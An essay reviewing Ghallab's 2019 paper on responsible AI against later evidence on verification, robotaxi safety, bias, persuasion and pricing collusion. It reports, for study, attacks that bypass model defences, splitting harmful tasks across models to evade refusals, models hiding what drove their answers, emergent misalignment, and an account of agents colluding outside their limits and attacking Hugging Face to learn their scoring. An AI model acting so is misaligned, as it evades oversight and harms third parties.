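# Malik Ghallab's "Responsible AI: requirements and challenges" and its argument for governance

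## The author, the essay and its argument in outline

"Responsible AI: Requirements and Challenges" is a seven-page position paper published in 2019 by Malik Ghallab, a French researcher in artificial intelligence and robotics. It discusses how to steer AI research towards uses that benefit society and how to address the risks of AI systems. His answer to the risks is largely political. He wants engineers to build safer systems and welcomes companies' ethical commitments, but thinks both will fall short without law and public policy.

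Ghallab never defines "responsible AI" in a single line, but he seems to mean researching and deploying AI for social benefit while also studying and reducing its risks. He thinks his colleagues neglect the risks. He complains that most AI publications advertise good intentions and excellent possible effects, and that few examine what could go wrong.

### A career in robots that plan

Ghallab grew up in Casablanca and moved to France in 1971, aged twenty. He became a research director at CNRS, the French national research centre, and worked at LAAS, its Laboratory for Analysis and Architecture of Systems in Toulouse. According to a CV reproduced on AMiner, an online index of researchers, he led the robotics and AI group there from 1995 to 2000, then the laboratory itself, with more than 600 staff and doctoral students, from 2003 to 2006. He then spent three and a half years as the executive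 for research and technology at Inria, the national institute for computer science and applied mathematics. He is now emeritus. According to his biography on the website of Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Automated Planning and Acting*, he has published over 200 papers and taken part in initiatives on socially responsible research.

Among AI researchers, Ghallab is best known for the textbooks on automated planning he wrote with Dana Nau of the University of Maryland and Paolo Traverso of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento. Their first book covers planning alone, their second combines planning with acting, and the latest, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), adds learning.

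In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program works out what actions an agent should take, and under what conditions, to reach a goal. The program bases the plan on a model of the world. When a robot carries out the plan among people, an error in the model can injure someone, so the builder needs a way to check beforehand what the robot will do.

That checking is called verification and validation, or V&V. Verification asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation asks whether the specification fits the system's purpose. Ghallab's colleague Félix Ingrand, who wrote surveys of AI and robotics with him, names the V&V of autonomous systems as his main current interest on his LAAS-CNRS page. In a keynote talk for the Grenoble computer science laboratory LIG, Ghallab himself described how engineers design complex systems by composing numerical models of the components, which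 allows them to prove properties of the whole. His claim in the essay that AI outruns the available methods of proof therefore does not come from distrust of such methods.

### What kind of paper it is

The journal *AI Perspectives* published the essay on 3 September 2019 as the third article of its first volume. The French open archive HAL holds Ghallab's own version as a preprint, and the abstract there describes *Responsible AI* as a position paper on "two interdependent objectives", fostering beneficial applications and mitigating risks.

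"Responsible AI: requirements and challenges" is a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report new results. Ghallab ran no experiment or survey, proved no theorem, built no model and collected no data. He rests his factual claims on some thirty works by other people, often citing them in a clause without describing what they found. The journal's founding editorial, Frank Kirchner's *AI-Perspectives* (2019), lists position papers as a format separate from research articles. In it, Kirchner announced that he had written one himself to provoke replies.

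In AI Perspectives' *Mission statement*, the editor, Kirchner, had already called integration the main challenge for AI in the coming decade. He meant joining areas such as reasoning, deep learning and robotics into systems that serve people. Ghallab makes much the same point as one of his main themes, and asks why so few researchers do this work.

### Fostering beneficial uses

Ghallab takes his targets from the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover hunger, health, education, water and much else. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, holds a summit on using AI to reach these goals, and he draws examples from the most recent one. Software can interpret satellite images for farming and conservation, help doctors and health agencies collect, process and share medical data about epidemics, and simulate a city so that planners see the effects of a decision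 before they make it. He adds education, water management and industrial production as other possible uses. Because governments had already agreed on the UN goals, Ghallab can use them without arguing over what counts as a benefit. He does not discuss what to do when two of the goals conflict.

Ghallab argues that such work, though useful, needs fostering partly because private investors look for high and rapid returns. A project to monitor the crops of poor farmers offers neither, least of all in its early phase, when nobody knows whether it will work. Ghallab praises a few non-profit foundations for funding exemplary projects, but he thinks the sums required can come only from public funding and international cooperation. He writes that all the OECD countries had a national plan for AI by 2019, yet their spending remained modest beside the research budgets of the few largest companies,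 though he gives no figures for this comparison. He proposes to scale up public money and concentrate it on a few key objectives.

The rest of his answer concerns how universities and research institutes work. The projects he has in mind call for integrative research, which combines several AI methods, or AI with other disciplines and the people affected, on a real problem. He insists that this is more than "a matter of application", meaning more than putting finished science to use.

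Suppose, to take an example that is not Ghallab's, that a team wants to warn farmers of crop failure. A learning program can pick out discoloured fields in satellite images, but it must also recognise the same field in pictures from different dates and sensors, which engineers call data association. To tell drought from disease, the system needs an ontology, which is organised knowledge of what kinds of things there are in a field and how they relate. And because the remedy depends on the cause, a correlation between colour and harvest is not enough. The team has to combine statistical learning, which starts from data, with causal reasoning, which starts from a model. The two use different mathematics, and how to combine them consistently is an open research problem within AI.

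The team also has to work with agronomists and farmers. Ghallab expects these collaborations to be even harder because the participants differ in culture and method, but he sees no other way to base the research on real needs. He also wants to measure success differently. A planning algorithm can be published for its attractive formal properties, but a crop warning system should be judged mainly by whether it works in the field.

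This work requires collaborations and field tests, which are slow, and academic incentives discourage it. Funders and hiring committees rely on bibliometrics, the counting of publications and citations, which favours researchers who pursue narrow questions within the assumptions of one community. Ghallab calls narrow work essential to the progress of science, but argues that researchers who choose broader work take a personal risk. He cites no study of how large the risk is, so the claim rests on his considerable experience. From 2001 to 2006 he directed Robea, a national interdisciplinary robotics programme that supported 33 projects and involved over 100 laboratories. He suggests that AI could learn from the earth and climate sciences, but does not say which of their arrangements it should copy.

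The question of careers reflects an attitude that Ghallab observes in many researchers. They still find it appealing to think that science is neutral about its uses, and that their job is to add to knowledge while society decides what to do with it. He rejects this in a sentence, on the ground that today's technical sciences, AI above all, are too intricate and move too fast for the view to hold any longer. One way to fill in his brief reasoning is that the neutral view assumes a recognisable point at which research ends and use begins, and enough time after that point for other people to deliberate. When a laboratory's method goes into a product within months, and the product's users supply the data for the next round of research, there is no such point and little time to deliberate.

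Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that scientists are the right people to take up the burden, since skill with algorithms gives them no special insight into employment or elections. Ghallab gives a modest reply near the end of the essay. AI scientists do not control how others use their work, but they know its limitations better than anyone and can explain them in public, and up to a point they can choose what to study. He does not go so far as to blame the field for harm. He thinks that whether an AI system turns out as Dr Jekyll or Mr Hyde depends on the historical, social and economic setting in which people deploy it. This is in some tension with his rejection of neutrality, because a technology whose good or bad effects depend on its setting sounds rather neutral. The two claims are compatible if the neutrality he rejects concerns the researcher's duties and not the tool.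 He is still working on the subject, and LAAS-CNRS's directory page *Malik Ghallab* lists a new preprint, already dated 2027, with a title about whether values in science call for neutrality or commitment.

### Three classes of risk

Most of the essay is about risk. Ghallab sorts the risks by who or what is exposed: physical systems that lives depend on, individual users, and society as a whole. He warns that these classes overlap and that many of the problems are not unique to AI.

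A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cost lives or do great economic or environmental damage. Ghallab's examples include surgical devices, autonomous vehicles, energy networks and defence systems. Aviation and some medical devices must pass strict certification, but few other industries require it. Because much AI software is opaque, he doubts that a manufacturer's informal description and declaration of conformity are enough. He wants engineers to extend verification and validation (V&V) to such software through simulation, testing and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has certain properties under stated assumptions. He also lists four open questions that hinder this work, about uncertainty, changing environments, systems with many components and systems that keep learning.

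For individual users, the dangers concern security and privacy. People now reach most digital information through AI, and they leave data behind even when they touch no device, for instance by walking past a camera with facial recognition. Ghallab describes the contract between a user and a platform as unbalanced. A user may in theory decide about her own data, but she has almost no say over the models a company builds from everyone's combined data. He wants lawyers and engineers to study remedies such as the data trust, a body that manages people's data on their behalf and negotiates its use with platforms.

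In the same passage, he lists among the public's "unfounded fears" the idea that machines with their own intentions might take control of humans, which he calls currently improbable. The essay accordingly has no separate discussion of alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour consistent with human goals and values. Ghallab has since addressed it in his seminar *The Alignment Problem in AI* (2026).

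The risks to society range from biased decisions and the manipulation of behaviour to lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Ghallab proposes judging them by a test of social acceptability, which covers a technology's long-term effects, including those on future generations, and its effects on social cohesion, human rights, the environment and international relations. He separates this from commercial success, so a technology can be adopted by millions of people and still fail the test. He repeated the point a few weeks later in an interview, CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* (2019), ahead of a Paris forum on AI that he was helping to organise. In the interview, he conceded that knowledge of these effects is patchy.

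Ghallab thinks engineers cannot deal with the social risks by giving machines a conscience. They can build systems that obey fixed constraints, such as privacy rules, but an artificial moral agent would be meant to settle ethical choices by moral principles. He finds it unclear what the specification of, for example, a moral automated weapon would contain.

### The argument for governance

Ghallab spreads his case for regulation through the discussion of risk. In order, its parts are roughly as follows.

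1. Companies and public bodies will deploy AI in many critical settings before researchers have learned to verify it, and some of the obstacles are mathematical limits that more effort will not remove.
2. Where technical remedies do exist, as they do for much of security and privacy, firms often fail to use them, because neither the market nor the law gives them enough reason to. Some harmful practices, such as manipulating users' behaviour, are profitable, and firms will continue them for as long as they go unregulated.
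3. Ethics guidelines and voluntary commitments are useful but cannot close this gap, and machines that make moral choices are no substitute. The urgent need is for regulation, public policy and international agreements.
4. Regulation is slow. A society takes decades to understand a problem, spread awareness of it and build up the political force to impose rules, and technology now moves much faster than that.
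5. Governments therefore have to act ahead of the harm, but nobody has models that predict what a given deployment will do to a society or an economy. They must find out by social experiments, limited and observed trials of a technology's social effects before its wide deployment, in which AI researchers and social scientists work together.

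## What proofs and tests show about making AI systems safe

Ghallab's case for law starts from the claim that companies will deploy AI in critical settings before anyone knows how to check it. His requirements make fairly clear what checking would involve. The builders of a safety-critical system should formally state their assumptions about its environment, and specify what it should do and the limits of its abilities. They should also determine its rates of error and false alarms, and how much its output changes when the data or parameters are slightly off.

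Engineers can do much of this for small systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and colleagues examined neural networks built to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and it learns their settings, called parameters, from examples. Each of these networks had 300 units and took in figures such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. One rule requires the network to advise a sharp right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The researchers' program either proves that no input in the stated range breaks the rule or finds one that does. They also showed that the task is NP-complete, so with every known method the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

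Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, are vastly bigger. They have roughly 100 billion to a trillion parameters, according to Ghallab's *GPT et les grands modèles du langage en Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), the written version of a November 2023 talk. But size may be the lesser problem, because nobody knows how to write "gives no dangerous medical advice" as a condition on numbers, as one can for a sharp right turn.

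Ghallab argues that engineers already know how to protect most digital products, and he blames poor deployment for the security flaws found in robot vacuum cleaners and voice assistants. He names adversarial examples as one hard open problem, and it is still open. These are inputs that an attacker alters, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network go wrong. An attacker can mislead a language model with words alone, including words on a web page that the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

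Ghallab also wants systems to explain themselves in terms the user understands and to disclose the criterion behind a recommendation, which he thinks designers often overlook. A program that picks the treatment with the longest expected survival is rational by that criterion, but its choice may still be wrong for a patient who would rather spend their remaining time at home. Language models readily give explanations, but these can leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues put hints in test questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

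### Four open questions

Ghallab wrote in 2019 that verification and validation (V&V) was well advanced for closed environments that engineers can model accurately. The four questions he calls outstanding arise because AI systems work in open environments.

**How uncertain is the system?** Ghallab's example is medical diagnosis. Conformal prediction is probably the best general answer so far. It replaces a model's single guess with a list of possible diagnoses. The engineer sets aside cases with known diagnoses, measures how badly the model scored the true diagnosis in each, and picks a cutoff that includes the true diagnosis in 90% of them. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores within the cutoff. The list will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, provided that new patients resemble the old ones. Patients in a different hospital may not, and even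 in the same hospital the 90% is an average, so the list can miss the true diagnosis more often for a minority of patients.

Language models are harder, because there is no fixed list of possible answers. Ghallab remarks in his talk that asking one "are you sure?" generally produces fanciful, unsupported replies. The way developers test the models is part of the cause. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that admits ignorance. Changing the scoring is easy enough and would reward better estimates of uncertainty, but it would not guarantee them.

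**Can an AI system tell when its assumptions fail, and adapt?** A system may give no sign that it is outside its familiar conditions. In an example from Ghallab's talk, a language model is trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols to determine whether a certain symbol occurs an odd or even number of times. It does well on new sequences of that length, but its performance drops quickly on much longer ones, even though the counting is no harder in principle.

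A driverless car can recognise that it has reached a limit and still create a hazard by how it responds. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a car from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to drive on. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. After more than two minutes, an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

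A developer can have a second program read the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues recommend this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but they call the opportunity fragile because further training could teach models to reason without writing their reasoning down. The hints that models left unmentioned in Chen and colleagues' experiment are already a reason for caution.

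In conventional engineering, each component has a contract that specifies what conditions its outputs will meet if its inputs meet certain others, and engineers check that these contracts fit together to show that the whole system is safe. A camera system that learned from examples has no such contract. Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal, Divya Gopinath and colleagues presented a partial solution in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). For an aircraft that taxis by camera, they left the neural network out of the proof and calculated what condition its outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. A monitor can check that condition while the aircraft moves, but the proof does not show that the network will meet it.

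Language models can be unsafe in combination even when each one behaves well alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt split harmful tasks into pieces. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking pieces to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weak model that refuses little. Together, the models completed tasks that the strong one would have refused and the weak one could not have done alone.

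Any proof or test applies to the version of a system that engineers checked, which is a problem if the system keeps learning. Most language models don't keep learning after release, because their developers fix the parameters beforehand. Ghallab counts this as a practical limitation, since training costs too much to repeat whenever there is news. But developers do adjust their models between releases, and customers adapt them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code. A tester who retested only the model's coding would have missed this. No known method carries an assurance over from one version to the next, so testers have to start more or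 less afresh each time.

For some tasks, checking the output instead of the system avoids all four questions. Ghallab's talk mentions AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language and learns only from those that a checker accepts. An accepted proof is correct, however opaque the program is. This method needs a formal definition of a correct output, which mathematics and some software have but medicine and driving mostly lack.

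### A driverless car and 275 million miles

Nobody can prove that a driverless car is safe in city traffic, so its makers have to count crashes. Ghallab wrote in 2019 that comparisons with human drivers raise hopes that are "still difficult to quantify". Comparing death rates is hardest because deaths are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how hard it is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

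Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly that deadly. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*). For 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than the benchmark, that chance has to fall to one in twenty:

*n* = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, come close. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 3.5 million short, or roughly a week's driving at the fleet's pace in early 2026.

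Mileage is no longer the obstacle, but the calculation also requires that nobody has died. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. The formula counts deaths regardless of fault, so one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

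The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's data because it covers all American roads, including freeways and country lanes. Waymo's published comparison covers city streets in five areas, and the company advises against using a national average. The formula also assumes a single constant driver, but Waymo pools the miles from every software release because dividing them by version would leave too few for each. Ghallab's question about systems that change over time therefore applies to these statistics too.

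The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo takes human crash rates from police records for the same areas and adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It follows the method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, provides an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study covering 2021 to 2024.

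| Comparison | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Any that a person would probably report to police | 68% fewer |

These numbers depend on which crashes are counted. Companies must report nearly every scrape, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, by a rough calculation from its published rates. IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies. Their overall result for Waymo varies by city, from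 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so the comparison leaves out some harm, including the pickup truck's fall from the freeway. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

None of this seems likely to overturn a gap of about 80% that two separate analyses found. Ghallab's remark was fair in 2019 but is now out of date for injuries on these streets. It still holds for deaths, and for other robotaxi firms, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. He also argued that the public accepts a victim of a machine much less readily than a victim of human error, and no crash rate can settle that. The evidence also came late for his purposes, because Waymo could only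 collect it by putting driverless cars among the public for years.

### When learnability is undecidable

Ghallab says that some obstacles to verification are limits of mathematics. Among other results, he cites the then-recent paper *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), in which Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran and colleagues described a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that a solution exists.

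The problem is similar to choosing an audience for an advertisement. Each possible visitor to a website is a point on the line from 0 to 1. Only finitely many points ever appear, but the learner isn't given those points or their frequencies. From a sample of visits, it must choose a finite set of points that will probably cover most future visits.

If the points were whole numbers, the learner could succeed by naming every number up to the largest in its sample, since a new visitor is unlikely to exceed all the earlier ones. This fails on a continuous line, because infinitely many points lie below any point except 0. The method can still be made to work by arranging the points in a different order, provided that the infinity of points on the line is not too large. The continuum hypothesis concerns how large this infinity is compared with others, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the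 standard axioms cannot settle it. If the hypothesis is true, the learner exists, but the axioms are also consistent with a line that has so many points that no such learner exists.

This result is deep but has few consequences for engineers. The definition requires only that a learner exist as a mathematical function, not that a computer be able to run it. A real computer stores numbers to finite precision, so it has finitely many points to deal with and can list them all. The result also doesn't affect the ordinary task of sorting examples into two classes, because a known quantity, the VC dimension, determines when that task is learnable. It matters mainly to theorists, who can no longer hope for a similar quantity covering every kind of learning.

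The older limits are more relevant to practice. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given property. But an engineer only needs to verify one particular program, and can design it so that a proof is possible. Ghallab concedes in his talk that most AI algorithms are hopelessly slow in the worst case but generally acceptable on average. The mathematical limits are real, but his argument depends less on them than on the difficulty of fully specifying what a system should do in an open world, which nobody can do.

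### Obeying rules and making moral choices

The same difficulty underlies his view of ethical machines. He accepts fixed constraints because engineers understand properties such as safety, privacy and freedom from bias well enough to formalise them. He disagrees with machine ethics, the field that studies how to give machines moral competence, about the artificial moral agent. He finds the specification of such an agent unclear, and without a specification the agent cannot be verified.

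Ghallab criticises the idea of machines at the top two levels of a four-level scale. In the philosopher James Moor's well-known version (2006), the levels are, from lowest to highest, machines that merely have ethical effects, machines whose designers built in safe behaviour, machines that reason explicitly about ethics, and full moral agents comparable to people. In his talk, Ghallab adds that machines have no motivations, desires or feelings that would give a moral choice any meaning. "Ethics by design" can therefore mislead people about who is responsible. In his view, responsibility always lies with the humans who design, deploy and use the machine.

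Machine ethicists reasonably reply that systems acting on their own will meet situations their designers never foresaw, and so need some working sensitivity to moral considerations. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen make this argument in *Moral Machines* (2009), and it does not require machines to have feelings. Fixed constraints do not remove the need, because they can conflict. A care robot told to protect a patient's health and to respect her wishes faces such a conflict when she refuses her medicine. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a robot for this case around 2010. It weighs benefit, harm and the patient's autonomy to decide when to remind her again and when to call a doctor. A learning program extracted the principle the robot uses from cases on which ethicists agree.

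Ghallab's objection is too sweeping for narrow tasks, where someone can write the specification. It still applies to his example of an automated weapon, because there is no comparable body of agreed cases to learn from. His distinction is harder to apply to language models, since users ask them for things that no rule anticipated and any response involves weighing one consideration against another. His point about responsibility still holds, since the Andersons' robot is not accountable for its decisions and they never suggested that it should be.

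Ghallab is only slightly more hopeful about building machines that are aligned with human values from the start. Such a machine would have to learn our values from what we specify or how we behave, and he finds neither coherent. He observes that humanity wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after centuries of moral effort, and regularly violates it. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could align a machine with human values as a whole, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could get one to refrain reliably from things that nearly everyone condemns.

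### Machines taking control

Ghallab called a machine takeover an "unfounded" fear, which was reasonable for the systems of 2019. But he grouped it with the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will grow beyond our control, and with machines that have emotions and consciousness, which makes the fear look stranger than it is. A machine can escape control without emotions or consciousness if it pursues a goal by means its operators have not allowed and they fail to stop it.

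METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive was apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored. This is far from ruling over people, and the motive was minor, but the agents acted together against another organisation and outside the limits their operators had set. People who fear losing control of such systems may be wrong about how far it will go, but their fear is no longer unfounded.

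Ghallab's emphasis has shifted somewhat. The section on risk in his 2023 talk covers biased advice, the mechanisation of skilled and rewarding jobs, armed robots, and machines that hold detailed information about the people they talk to and can manipulate them. He says these manipulative machines threaten human autonomy and freedom, but he attributes the danger to the profit and power that drive technical development. The section still does not discuss an AI takeover. He writes that neither the worst outcome nor the best is the most probable.

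The abstract of Ghallab's February 2026 seminar comes closer to the worry about machines taking control of humans. It lists "low controllability" among the features that distinguish AI's safety and security problems from those of other technical systems. It also calls ethical alignment an open problem that autonomous AI agents make more critical. The abstract does not mention machines taking control, so it does not retract the 2019 remark.

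## What studies and forecasts show about the social risks

Ghallab's test of social acceptability covers the long term, social cohesion, human rights together with a community's own values, and global constraints. By cohesion he means employment, the sharing of resources, inclusion and social recognition. A driverless car that injures fewer people than a human driver could still do badly on this test, because many people drive for a living and crash rates don't measure how robotaxis would affect them.

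Ghallab doesn't say how to measure any of this, who should apply the test, or what to do with a technology that does well on one part and badly on another. The test therefore works better as a list of questions than as a standard. His claims about particular risks are easier to check.

### Corporate power and surveillance

Ghallab discusses the concentration of power only in passages about privacy, but together they make a fairly clear argument. The contract between user and platform is unbalanced because a few corporations with huge economic and legal resources offer services that people consider essential to social life, and what users give up in return is largely hidden. Each user's "digital trace" keeps growing, and she may never be able to erase it. It feeds profitable models built from pooled data, over which she has little say.

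In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models infer facts such as home town, income and sex from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It could guess so well because it had learned from a vast number of other people's sentences. Guarding one's own data therefore gives limited protection, because a company can predict much of it from what others have shared. The experiment measured what a company could infer, but not how often companies do this or what harm results.

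The evidence on corporate power comes mostly from individual cases. Chatham House (2024), the British foreign-policy institute, cites Ukraine in 2022–23, where the resistance relied on Elon Musk's Starlink satellite internet and it was unclear who decided where the service would be available. It adds that companies' terms of service now set norms on privacy and free expression for billions of people. Ghallab wants data trusts to bargain on users' behalf. This would help with privacy but do little about a dependence like Ukraine's.

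### Bias and fairness audits

Ghallab wants users to be warned about systems that are biased on purpose, such as a recommender that promotes its owner's products. He worries more about hidden bias in systems that are supposed to be neutral. He cites reports of bias by gender, ethnicity and seniority in health, banking, recruitment and public services, which he attributes mostly to opaque programs and skewed training data.

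In October 2019, the month after the essay appeared, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published what is now the standard example of algorithmic bias. American hospitals were picking patients for extra care with a program that used predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could discover the bias only because they had both the program's scores and the patients' records, which supports Ghallab's proposal that regulators require fairness audits as part of certification.

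An auditor must first decide what fairness means, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 borrowers in one group will default, and 20 of 100 in another. A program catches 80% of the defaulters in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in both groups do default. It treats the groups equally on those two measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while their default rates differ and the program makes mistakes. Engineers can formalise each kind of fairness, as Ghallab says, but a regulator has to choose between them.

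Audits also help only if employers carry them out. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. For a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

### Manipulation and democracy

Ghallab thinks that techniques for modelling and shaping people's behaviour are becoming more effective and profitable. His political example is Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users for use in election campaigns. The scandal is good evidence that Facebook guarded its data loosely, but nobody has shown that the consultancy changed many votes.

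AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with an AI model or a human, without knowing which. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It also raised more money than canvassers for Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

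The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could rarely tell them apart. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

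These participants were paid and typically spent 14 minutes on the conversation. Ghallab's fear is closer to a company quietly steering people who came for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted in naturally over eight weeks. The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

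The covert campaign shifted support by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. More exposure doesn't seem to have helped, since the users whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances were no more persuaded than the others. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so manipulation has a commercial cost that Ghallab leaves out of his argument about incentives.

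The gap between 1 and 21 would probably narrow with time, because the researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the effect in their study remained after several months. If the 21-point effect faded as much, about 3 points would remain, which is enough to decide a close election, but only if a campaign could get most voters to complete the conversation.

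Ghallab wrote before modern chatbots and was thinking largely of social media. Experiments there have also found modest effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days. Reducing posts hostile to the other party warmed users' feelings towards it by about two points on a 100-point scale. These experiments compare individuals within the same society, so they cannot measure the effects of politicians and newspapers adapting over a decade to the feeds everyone uses.

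On this evidence, Ghallab is right that AI can change minds, but covert manipulation looks weaker than he feared. He suggested that AI research could help detect it, and Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could detect it too, because a chatbot that persuades people leaves evidence in its replies. A more visible danger is that AI companies decide which positions their models will argue for. If every campaign comes to depend on the same few models, the companies that make them gain influence over every campaign.

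### Prices that rise without an agreement

Ghallab warns that pricing programs which learn, maximise profit and react to one another can raise prices as a cartel would, without an explicit agreement. Authorities would find this difficult to prosecute, because cartel law generally requires proof of an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested the idea in a simulated market. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program estimates the long-term profit from every price it could charge, given the prices all the firms charged in the previous round. It experiments a lot at first, updates its estimates after each round, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest estimated profit.

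The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When one program undercut the other, the rival responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter it. The result held with more firms, and with firms whose costs or demand differed.

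The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a very simple market, longer than a real shop would wait. Language models have weakened this objection. When Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulation, it reached high prices within a few hundred rounds.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, also provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. The researchers had no list of stations that had bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. In markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, by 28% in a 2020 draft of the study. If the software only predicted demand better, stations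 with no competitors should have gained too. This is good evidence for Ghallab's claim, though it comes from one industry and relies on guesses about which stations used the software.

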